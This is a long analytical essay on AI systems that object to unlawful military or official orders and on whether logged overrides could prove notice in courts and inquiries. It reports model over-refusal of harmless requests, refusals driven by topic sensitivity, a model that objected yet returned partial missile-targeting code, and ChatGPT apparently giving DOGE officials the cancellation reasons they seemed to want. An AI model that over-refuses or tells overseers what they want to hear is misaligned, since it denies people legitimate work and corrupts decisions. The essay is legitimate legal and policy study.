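An invented example shows how much the false alarm rate matters. Out of 10,000 instructions, 100 are unlawful, and the system objects to 90 of those.

| | False alarm rate of 10% | False alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to unlawful instructions | 90 | 90 |
| Objections to lawful instructions | 990 | 99 |
| Share of objections that concern an unlawful instruction | 8.3% | 47.6% |
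| Unlawful instructions with no objection | 10 | 10 |
| Lawful instructions with no objection | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Share of silences that concern an unlawful instruction | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The same result follows from the odds. Before the system responds, the odds that an instruction is unlawful are 1 to 99. An objection multiplies those odds by the share of unlawful instructions that the system catches, here 0.9, divided by the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the multiplier is 9 and the odds become 9 to 99, or a one in twelve chance that the instruction is unlawful. With a rate of 1 per cent, the multiplier is 90 and the odds become 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

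The colonel's lawyer could use the first column of the table. An expert would testify that eleven out of twelve of the system's objections were mistaken, which would support the colonel's claim that she took this one for another false alarm. But one chance in twelve of unlawfully bombing a clinic is a serious risk, and a phone call might have been enough to check. The judges in Galić's case expected a commander who kept receiving complaints to investigate them, even though he had heard that many were unfounded.

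A court would therefore need to know how much work the checking involved. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the American government credits AI tools with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. At that pace, and with the same invented rates, the worse system would raise 108 objections a day, 9 of them justified. If each took twenty minutes to check, the staff would need to do 36 hours of checking a day. The better system would raise about 19 objections, which would take a little over six hours. An official with the worse system could plausibly say that nobody could have checked them all. The prosecution might reply that she should have approved fewer targets.

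The false-alarm defence also works only if unlawful orders are rare. In a headquarters where one order in five is unlawful, even the worse system is right in 69 per cent of its objections, because it objects to 18 unlawful orders and 8 lawful ones in every 100 issued. To tell the court how often the system's objections were wrong, an expert would first have to estimate how often that headquarters issued unlawful orders, and the defence might prefer not to raise that question.

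Reducing the false alarm rate makes an objection far more informative but hardly changes what an official can infer from silence. That depends mostly on the miss rate. If the system misses 10 per cent of unlawful instructions, its silence lowers the chance that an instruction is unlawful from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If it misses 70 per cent, the official learns almost nothing from its silence, because the chance falls only to about 0.7 per cent.

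A defence lawyer could mislead a jury with the 0.1 per cent figure. It covers all the instructions that passed without an objection, and almost none of those will reach a court. At a trial, the prosecution has usually brought other evidence that the order was unlawful, and the system fails to object to a tenth of unlawful orders. The lack of an objection is still relevant to what the official believed at the time.

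### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that objects to people's decisions. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a high dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of these alerts. A 2020 review by Poly and colleagues found nearly the same range, 46 to 96 per cent.

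Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that hospital doctors had overridden about 73 per cent of the alerts they studied, and that about 60 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. The remaining 40 per cent looked the same on the screen. If an official overrides most objections, and is usually right to, an investigator can learn very little about any one override from the total.

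Radiologists seem to have a similar experience with newer AI. The survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* asked 65 of them about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits. About half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

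This is an opinion survey, so the radiologists may have paid more attention to the warnings in practice than their answers suggest. But if officials react the same way, a recorded objection would rarely change their minds, and the lack of one would reassure them.

Designers could have the system stop only for the gravest problems and log the rest without asking for an override. Officials would then see fewer objections and might take them more seriously. But a system set to object less often will also miss more unlawful orders, so the defence will have more cases where it can point to the lack of an objection.

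### How well language models recognise unlawful orders

Researchers do not seem to have measured both error rates on realistic orders from a superior, but several tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring one of them. Models do best when the request is openly criminal. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 requests, such as how to disguise soldiers as civilians, that each violate one of the 161 rules in the Red Cross's list of customary laws of war. The models refused between 88.8 and 100 per cent of the requests.

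The models were less reliable at giving reasons, which a court would need. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 per cent of the requests but gave reasons in only 8 per cent of cases, usually just apologising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave reasons in 80 per cent. A standing instruction to mention the relevant law raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 25 to 98 per cent, so developers can fix much of this problem without retraining.

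In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful request but at first answered only 65.5 per cent of the harmless ones, which suggests a false alarm rate of about 34 per cent. If 1 instruction in 100 were unlawful, only about 3 per cent of its objections would concern an unlawful one. The standing instruction raised its answers to harmless requests to 94.4 per cent, which would raise that share to about 15 per cent.

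The requests were short and blunt, as Mavi and colleagues acknowledge, and few officials would phrase an order that way. In a more technical request, the researchers asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and then call a missile-launch function. The models objected, but some still returned part of the code. A log of such an exchange would show that the system both objected and helped, though nobody had overridden its objection. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusal rates encouraging but fragile, because they may not hold up in long conversations, under deliberate attempts to get round the refusals, or when the AI works largely on its own.

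Results from longer simulations support that worry. GPT-4o refused almost 99 per cent of the requests from Mavi and colleagues. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used it and two other models as decision-makers in 90 simulated international crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent, and they accepted more expected civilian deaths late in a crisis than at the start. Choosing a target is a different task from objecting to someone else's choice, but a model that drifts towards civilian targets over a long crisis may not reliably object when an official does the same.

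*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest figure to a miss rate. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real wars since 1945, with the names removed, and measured the share of applicable legal limits that appeared in each model's answers. The share was 90.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 84.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and 82.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was between 25 and 30 per cent for three small models that can run on a laptop. Armies may need small models where they have no reliable connection to a data centre, and the absence of an objection from a model that weak would be almost worthless as evidence. *WARBENCH* used three of the nine models as graders, though they had to follow checklists by military lawyers.

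They also found that refusals could have little to do with the law. The three large commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused a similarly violent scenario from the former Soviet region. Such a refusal in a log might reflect a company's caution about a sensitive subject, which is another reason to require the system to state its legal grounds.

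*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured false refusals more directly, by testing 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules, all of which a model could properly answer. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent, and most models rarely or never refused. Phrases such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals. The low refusal rate on exam questions is encouraging, but the test didn't measure how often a model would object to a lawful order because the file supporting it was incomplete.

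Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests like these reveal little about how people and software behave together under time pressure and in a chain of command. They add that developers do not include the law of war in the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. A government could produce better figures for a trial itself. Every month, military lawyers could review a random sample of cases from each headquarters, including cases where the model did not object, and store the results with the model version. Without such figures, each side would probably hire an expert who prefers a different benchmark.

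### The person whose name is on the override

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it can take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

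One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. An indicator light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misjudged what was happening. Much of the blame went to the operators, although other people had designed the panel and the operators' training.

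An official who overrides an objection has more control than those operators did, because she can read the warning and stop, but she may have very little time to do either. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, and a legal officer who has thirty seconds to advise. The officer did not build the system and cannot fully audit it, but has to answer for the strike under Australian law. A system that objects might give the officer a warning to consider in the same ninety seconds.

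In the colonel's case, a general might have telephoned at 02:05 and told her to hit the building. The log begins at 02:10 with her instruction, and every entry is accurate. At a trial she could say the general gave the order, and he could deny it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the term "responsibility scrutability" for whether outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action. This log would seem to score very well on that measure because it contains a name, a time and a reason, even though it omits the general.

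She might still deserve to be convicted, like the generals who passed down the Commissar Order. But it would be unjust to convict her while the general was only a witness or never appeared.

A designer could add a field where the official names whoever instructed her, and have the system immediately send the objection to anyone named there. The general would then have to confirm the order, deny it while the aircraft was still on the ground, or leave the message unanswered. The colonel would have a selfish reason to fill in the field. The Cove also suggests requiring a second person's approval for AI-recommended strikes above a certain threshold. That would help most if the second person had to be senior to the first, as in the German rule on remonstration, because adding a second junior person's name would not help.

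The field would not be reliable in every case. A general could order the colonel to leave it blank, and an ambitious colonel could name a general who had said nothing. But a colonel ordered to leave it blank would at least learn what the general intended, and a false entry would reach the named general within seconds.

### Who ordered the second strike

On 2 September 2025, American forces fired on a boat they suspected of carrying drugs, and about 41 minutes later they fired again and killed two survivors. Someone apparently described this strike to the GenAI.mil chatbot three months later. By then, people in Washington were arguing about both the law and who had made the decision.

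The Washington Post had reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a spoken order before the attack to "kill everybody", and that this led commanders to make the second strike. The administration denied it. According to Fox News, the Pentagon said that Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in command, authorised the second strike and that Hegseth had no part in it. Officials said Hegseth monitored the first strike but did not view the footage of the second. Hegseth wrote publicly that Bradley had his "100% support".

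Bradley gave a similar account to members of Congress in closed hearings on 4 December. He reportedly denied that Hegseth had ever given an order to kill everyone and said he had ordered the second strike himself. His reasons were that part of the boat was still afloat and seemed to hold cocaine, and that the survivors might have been rescued and carried on trafficking. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, found this convincing and called the strike lawful.

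The law of war forbids attacks on helpless shipwrecked people unless they resume fighting. Anderson and Orpett argue that the strike was hard to justify even if one accepts the administration's claim to be at war with drug cartels. The boat no longer worked, and the men did not appear to have a radio. Almost any shipwrecked sailor might be rescued and return to the fight, so Bradley's reasoning would permit attacks on nearly all of them. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, told Fox News that killing shipwrecked people is "a textbook war crime" and that nobody needs a lawyer to know it.

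Critics also disagreed with the administration about how far up the responsibility went. Anderson and Orpett describe Hegseth and the White House as trying to shift the blame to Bradley. They add that the strike may have resulted from the legal theory behind the campaign, which appears to treat drug smuggling as an armed attack on the United States. If they are right, the people who adopted that theory share the responsibility, whatever Hegseth said that day.

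An override record would have settled some of this. ABC News reported a military lawyer was present, and Cotton said dozens of lawyers had watched the strikes. But the public did not learn what advice the lawyer gave or whether anyone objected. The 41 minutes between the strikes left time to record an objection and an answer.

But the record would not have settled the argument about Hegseth. The entry for the second strike would carry Bradley's name whether or not Hegseth gave a spoken order before the first. Bradley was an admiral rather than a junior officer, but he was still the person closest to the act with the authority to approve it, and the system would have prompted him. The entry would also have omitted the people who developed the legal theory, because they made their decision earlier and in another building.

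### What mock jurors did with an ignored AI warning

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI warning affects how people judge someone who did not act on it. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). The participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other it was a chest abnormality, where the delay in treatment ended in death. Participants decided, as jurors would, whether the radiologist was liable.

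The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The results below are for the brain bleed and come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI also found nothing, with its error rate | About a third |
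| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| AI found the bleed, with its error rate | Lower than without the error rate |

Ignoring an AI warning raised the radiologist's chance of losing by nearly 20 percentage points, compared with the version that did not mention AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did slightly better than when AI was not mentioned. The error rate in that version was the share of the AI's "nothing found" results that were wrong. Bernstein said that error rates made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI, and suggested that people otherwise tend to think of AI as magic.

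Based on these results, prosecutors of officials can expect a recorded objection to make jurors harsher, though the defence can expect some of that effect to disappear once an expert explains the false alarm rate. The results also slightly support the silence defence, since an AI that found nothing seemed to help the radiologist's defence, especially when its error rate was given.

The percentages probably do not apply to prosecutions. The participants read short descriptions of a negligence case in which the radiologist might have to pay compensation. A criminal jury has to be sure of guilt, and it hears both sides and discusses the evidence. Professional judges decide cases at international tribunals, and they might react less to the word "AI". The AI in the experiment also made a correct factual claim about something the radiologist was supposed to find. An objection to an order is partly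 a legal opinion, and a jury may sympathise with an official's military or political reasons for rejecting it.

The participants also judged only the radiologist, so the experiment can't show whether they would rather have blamed the hospital that chose the software or a manager who told the radiologist to work faster. Elish's theory predicts that the person nearest the machine takes too much of the blame, and testing it would require giving jurors someone else to hold responsible.

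The same research team tried a variation with nearly 300 new mock jurors, again using a missed brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault after he or she had read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Jurors may forgive someone who rejects a warning after visibly taking care. An override screen could record what an official looked at between the objection and her decision, and the colonel had four minutes in which to open the surveillance reports. AJMC (2026) cautions that the results may not generalise or predict real verdicts, and that it is unknown whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI had found nothing.

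## Whether a court or inquiry could use the record

Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for ignoring an AI warning. In a real trial, a judge would first have to decide whether the jury could see the warning. That decision would depend mostly on what the prosecutor wanted to prove with it.

### Proving notice or proving illegality

If prosecutors tried the colonel in an American federal court, they could offer the system's message as proof that the strike was unlawful, because the system called it unlawful and was right. Or they could offer it only as proof that she had read, at 02:10, that the building was a protected site and that nobody seemed to have warned the people inside. A court-martial would apply military rules of evidence that closely follow the federal ones.

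The choice matters because of the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what the statement asserts. American courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question whoever made it. But the rule doesn't apply if the statement is offered only to show that the accused heard it, since nobody then has to rely on its truth. If a mechanic tells a driver that his brakes are failing, and the driver sets off and hits someone, a prosecutor can use the warning to show that the driver knew of the danger. To show that the brakes were failing, the prosecutor needs someone who has examined the car.

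Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a statement can prove someone's state of mind only if that person heard it. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence. The trial judge need not be sure that the accused read the message, as long as a jury could reasonably find that she did. That would be easy to show for the colonel, who typed a reply to the objection within four minutes. It would be harder for a general who received an automatic copy at 02:15 and says he was asleep, unless the system recorded that he had opened it.

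The message would be weak and unnecessary as proof of illegality. Judges decide what the law requires, and they generally don't let witnesses tell a jury that someone's conduct was illegal, even if the witness is a law professor. The prosecutor would have to prove the facts with other evidence, such as images of patients at the door, and the judge would explain the law.

The record also contains the colonel's own words, which prosecutors could use against her. Her lawyer could probably offer "Clinic empty since Tuesday" to prove that she believed the clinic was empty, under the hearsay exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time. The statement would be hearsay if the lawyer offered it to prove that the clinic was empty. Both sides would therefore get most of the exchange in front of the jury but would need other evidence about the clinic.

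Jurors might treat the objection as proof that the strike was illegal, even if the judge told them not to. A judge who thought this risk substantially outweighed the value of the evidence could keep the message out.

### Proving that the log is genuine

The prosecutor must also authenticate the log by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what she claims. One method, in Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that produced the log and show that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, a technician has been able to certify many computer records in writing instead of testifying live, and can do the same for copies checked by comparing hash codes. A hash chain with an outside copy would suit that procedure well.

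Critics object that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an October 2025 memorandum for the rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine-made evidence. The two questions are easy to separate for an AI objection. The log is genuine if these words appeared on the colonel's screen at 02:10, even if the objection was wrong and therefore unreliable. A genuine log is enough to prove that the colonel had notice of the objection.

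English courts make this step easier for prosecutors, with disastrous results in one set of cases. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament then repealed the requirement, and judges relied instead on a common-law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption as being that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

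The Post Office used records from Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, to prosecute the subpostmasters who ran its branches. Horizon showed money missing when it was not. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024. Probable Futures, a group of academics, told the Ministry of Justice that subpostmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly. The records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

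Those prosecutors used Horizon's figures to prove that money was missing, so their cases depended on the figures being true. A prosecutor who uses an AI objection as notice needs the logging software to be right about what appeared on the screen, when it appeared and who was logged in, whether or not the model was right. Fujitsu staff could change a branch's Horizon accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and the Post Office denied it for years. If an administrator at headquarters could secretly change an override log in the same way, an innocent colonel would be as badly placed as the subpostmasters were. The colonel's lawyers would need the software's fault reports and a list of everyone who could edit the entries.

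The ministry asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in January 2025. Probable Futures wanted the burden of proving that software is reliable to shift to prosecutors and developers. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform after the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its report. The article pointed out that a bug in the court service's own software had caused evidence to be lost or to appear lost, and that someone had covered it up. The ministry has closed its call for evidence, the government that issued it left office in 2026, and the presumption still seems to be the law.

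### Questioning a model

A lawyer can't usefully cross-examine a language model. She could type questions into it in court, but the model would have no memory of the night of the strike and would generate new text about its earlier output.

American courts have mostly concluded that machine output isn't hearsay, because under the hearsay rule only a person can make a statement. In 2015 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Google Earth. A man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors produced a satellite image on which the program had automatically placed a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The judges held that the marker was not hearsay because a program had made it.

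Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in "Machine Testimony" (2017) that this reasoning leaves a gap. A jury that relies on a machine's claim trusts the machine much as it would a witness. The machine may be wrong because of its design, ambiguous output or faulty analysis, which Roth called "black box dangers". If courts exempt machines from the hearsay rule and put nothing in its place, a program's conclusion may face less testing than a human expert's.

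She proposed letting the other side attack a machine's credibility by means other than cross-examination, rather than excluding the evidence. Her remedies include giving the defence access to the program before trial, so that it can run the program with different inputs, and disclosing what the machine has previously reported on the same subject. Courts could also hear from the machine's designers, instruct juries about its weaknesses, or require corroboration. She also argued that a machine can count as a "witness" under a defendant's constitutional right to confront adverse witnesses, but courts have generally not adopted that view.

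Roth's concern largely doesn't apply when a prosecutor uses an objection to show notice, because the jury doesn't have to accept that the objection was correct. The colonel's lawyer may still raise the issue to argue that the system was unreliable and that the colonel could therefore reasonably ignore it. To show this, the lawyer would need the access that Roth describes.

That access is most useful if the same version of the model can still run. An expert would need the model's parameters, its standing instructions and settings, and a copy of the protected-sites database as it stood that night. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one rerun would prove little. If the expert ran the colonel's instruction 200 times and the model objected 190 times, the true rate of objection would probably lie between 91 and 97 per cent, and the original objection was typical. If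 it objected 60 times, the colonel's lawyer could argue that the model would probably not have objected on another night. A court can't run this test on a human adviser, because the adviser would remember being asked before.

AI companies routinely withdraw old models, so a government would have to require its suppliers to keep every version for as long as a prosecution remained possible, which for war crimes may mean indefinitely. A different model would be a poor substitute because it might give a different result. In a New York murder case in 2016, one DNA-analysis program linked the accused to a sample and another did not.

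### The proposed Rule 707

The federal rules committee has been working on the gap that Roth described. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish a draft Rule 707 for comment, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026, after receiving comments, the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it for further study.

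The revised draft covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert who can explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, and the other side would have to get reasonable notice.

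Roth's comments seem to have influenced the redrafting, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. To those who feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert, she replied that "the status quo already allows this". Civil-liberties lawyers told the committee that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

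The delay probably matters little for recorded objections. If a prosecutor used a lawyer's memorandum to show what an official had been told, nobody would treat it as expert testimony, so an AI objection used for the same purpose should also fall outside the rule. The rule might apply to the defence more often. Suppose the colonel's system had not objected, and her lawyer told the jury that this showed the strike was lawful. He would be relying on the machine's conclusion, so under the draft he would usually need an expert, whom the prosecutor could then question about the system's miss rate. He would not need an expert if he argued only that the lack of an objection had reassured her.

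### What the record proves under the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no general ban on hearsay. Its judges sit without a jury and weigh the value of each item of evidence against any unfairness it might cause. Whether an override record helped to convict anyone there would depend on the mental elements required by the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998.

Article 30 applies to most crimes and requires "intent and knowledge". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. An accused person generally doesn't need to know that the act is a crime. The system's legal warning that the strike appears unlawful therefore adds little to a case against the colonel, though its factual warning that the building is on the protected list adds more. But receiving that warning doesn't prove she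 was aware of the fact, and she wrote that she thought the clinic was empty.

Under Article 28, which covers command responsibility, the test of knowledge for a military commander is whether he knew of the crimes or "should have known". For a civilian superior, such as a minister, it is whether he knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. An override record fits the civilian test best, because a minister who signs an override has consciously disregarded information. His lawyers would cite the AI's false alarm rate to argue that the information did not "clearly" indicate crimes.

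Article 28 requires more than proof that the accused knew about the crimes. The ICC's trial judges convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 of failing to stop his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, mainly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could have done about the crimes. A better record of what he knew would not have changed their view of what he could have done.

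Under Article 33, the pilot can plead superior orders to a war crime only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". He would have trouble claiming ignorance if the objection appeared on his screen, but if the override appeared there too, he could say a senior officer had considered the problem and dismissed it.

| Provision | Who it concerns here | What the record helps to prove | What would remain in dispute |
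|---|---|---|---|
| Article 30 | The colonel | Someone told her the building was protected | Whether she believed it |
| Article 28, military | The general | A warning reached him, if the system sent a copy | What he could have done, and whether he did it |
| Article 28, civilian | A minister who signs overrides | He set the information aside deliberately | Whether it clearly indicated crimes |
| Article 33 | The pilot | He had reason to think the order unlawful | Whether the override reassured him |

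The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ICC. The court can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, but it would have to get the log from a government that doesn't recognise its authority.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The closest real case about officials and an AI's answers concerns research grants. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in May 2026. The account below comes mainly from McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

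The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had sent two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants. NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the President had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as not applicable.

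He pasted in short descriptions of the grants, 1,162 of them according to exhibits published by one plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS). With each he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer "factually in less than 120 characters", to begin with "Yes." or "No." and add a brief explanation, and not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". He did not define DEI, and he testified that he had not known how ChatGPT understood it.

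ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American war veterans, but no for a reading programme that served veterans in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

McMahon wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them in these answers. When the government's lawyers argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had adopted the answers by copying them into its lists. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's answer and disagreeing with it. McMahon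 ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

ChatGPT helped in this case and did not object to anything. The case was also civil, and nobody has been prosecuted. The plaintiffs sued the officials only in their official capacity and wanted the cancellations undone.

Even so, the ruling suggests how a judge might handle an override record. McMahon used the answers as evidence of why officials had acted, and it didn't matter that many of them were nonsense. She could attribute them to the government because the government had adopted them. An official who overrides an objection has rejected it, so a court could not treat the objection as the official's own view, but it would still be evidence of what the official had been told.

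The objector in the case was a person, Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the NEH. He emailed Fox on 1 April that where the stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The cancellation letters went out over McDonald's name, although DOGE staff had typed the signature. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon relied on his email, among other evidence, to find that DOGE had decided. Like Keitel's note, the exchange showed who had overruled whom. With only the letters, a court would have had the wrong man's name. An override screen could also record the wrong name if someone else used the colonel's login.

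The plaintiffs did not get this evidence easily. The government first produced 27 documents and described them as the complete record of the decision. None of them mentioned ChatGPT or DOGE's part in choosing the grants. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more documents.

Other messages may be gone. The plaintiffs sought sanctions, alleging that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had discussed the cuts on Signal, which can delete messages automatically, and had failed to preserve the messages. McMahon assumed, without deciding, that the officials should have kept the messages and could not now replace them. She still refused sanctions because the plaintiffs had not shown that the loss had harmed their case or that the officials had meant to deprive them of evidence. Harm would have been hard to show because the plaintiffs had already won using the emails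 and spreadsheets. A plaintiff with no surviving emails could more plausibly claim harm, but might lack the evidence to prove it.

### Immunity, pardons and secrecy

A complete and admissible record would be of little use in a criminal trial of an American president. In Trump v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers, such as the pardon, and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. A prosecutor can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's functions. A president has no immunity for unofficial acts, but a court may not examine his motives to decide which acts are unofficial.

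Five of the nine justices also held that prosecutors may not use evidence of immune official acts even to prove a crime not covered by immunity. In a bribery case, prosecutors could use the public record to show that the president performed the act he took money for, but they could not use his or his advisers' private records to examine why he did it. A log showing that an AI system warned the president and he overruled it would almost certainly be one of those private records.

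Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that a president who orders a Navy commando team to assassinate a political rival would be immune. If she is right, an objection to that order would not help a prosecutor. The majority accused the dissenters of exaggerating but did not explain why her example was wrong.

The ruling protects only presidents. A defence secretary or a colonel could still face trial, unless the president pardoned them. A president can pardon any federal or military offence, including one that nobody has charged yet. In 2019 Donald Trump pardoned an army officer, Mathew Golsteyn, who was awaiting trial for murdering an Afghan prisoner. A pardon does not cover crimes under state law, lawsuits for damages, or charges in foreign and international courts.

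A pardon can prevent even a good record from being used at trial, as happened in the Iran-Contra affair. Caspar Weinberger kept private notes of the December 1985 meeting at which he objected to the arms sales. In 1992, prosecutors charged him with several offences, including lying about the notes. President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice-president, pardoned him and five others on Christmas Eve, twelve days before the trial was due to begin.

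An administration can also try to withhold the record. Executive privilege protects confidential communications with the president, and a related privilege covers advice that officials receive before a decision. An AI objection closely resembles such advice. Neither privilege is absolute. In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations for a criminal trial, and courts often refuse to protect advice that may reveal government misconduct.

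The state secrets privilege is stronger, and lets the government withhold evidence from a civil case if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established its modern form in 1953, in a lawsuit by the widows of three civilians killed in a military aircraft crash. The judges accepted the government's claim without reading the accident report. When the report became public decades later, the families said it showed poor maintenance rather than secrets, but an appeals court refused to reopen the case.

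A criminal court can't simply proceed without evidence that the defence needs. A 1980 statute lets prosecutors offer a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government still refuses to release the original, the judge may dismiss the charge. The colonel's lawyer could exploit this by asking for every classified objection from her headquarters that year.

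### Why inquiries may use it first

Most of these obstacles apply to trials. A public inquiry doesn't have to prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it isn't bound by the courts' rules on hearsay. Under the British Inquiries Act of 2005, the chair decides the procedure and can order people to produce documents. The chair can't rule on criminal or civil liability, but may find facts even if people are likely to infer liability from them.

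An inquiry has already used a record very close to an override record. On 24 January 2003 Sir Michael Wood, the chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, wrote to the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, that invading Iraq without United Nations Security Council authority would amount to the crime of aggression. Straw replied five days later, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He added a version of the false-alarm defence, saying that as home secretary he had often received firm legal advice that turned out to be open to dispute.

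The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot published both documents in January 2010 and questioned both men about them. Wood said it was probably the only time a minister had rejected his legal advice. The inquiry's 2016 report did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it found the way the government had settled the question "far from satisfactory".

No English court has used the exchange to judge anyone's guilt. In 2017 the High Court refused to let an Iraqi general bring a private prosecution against Straw, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former attorney general, because aggression is not a crime in English law. Although the record was about as good as such a record can be, only an inquiry could use it.

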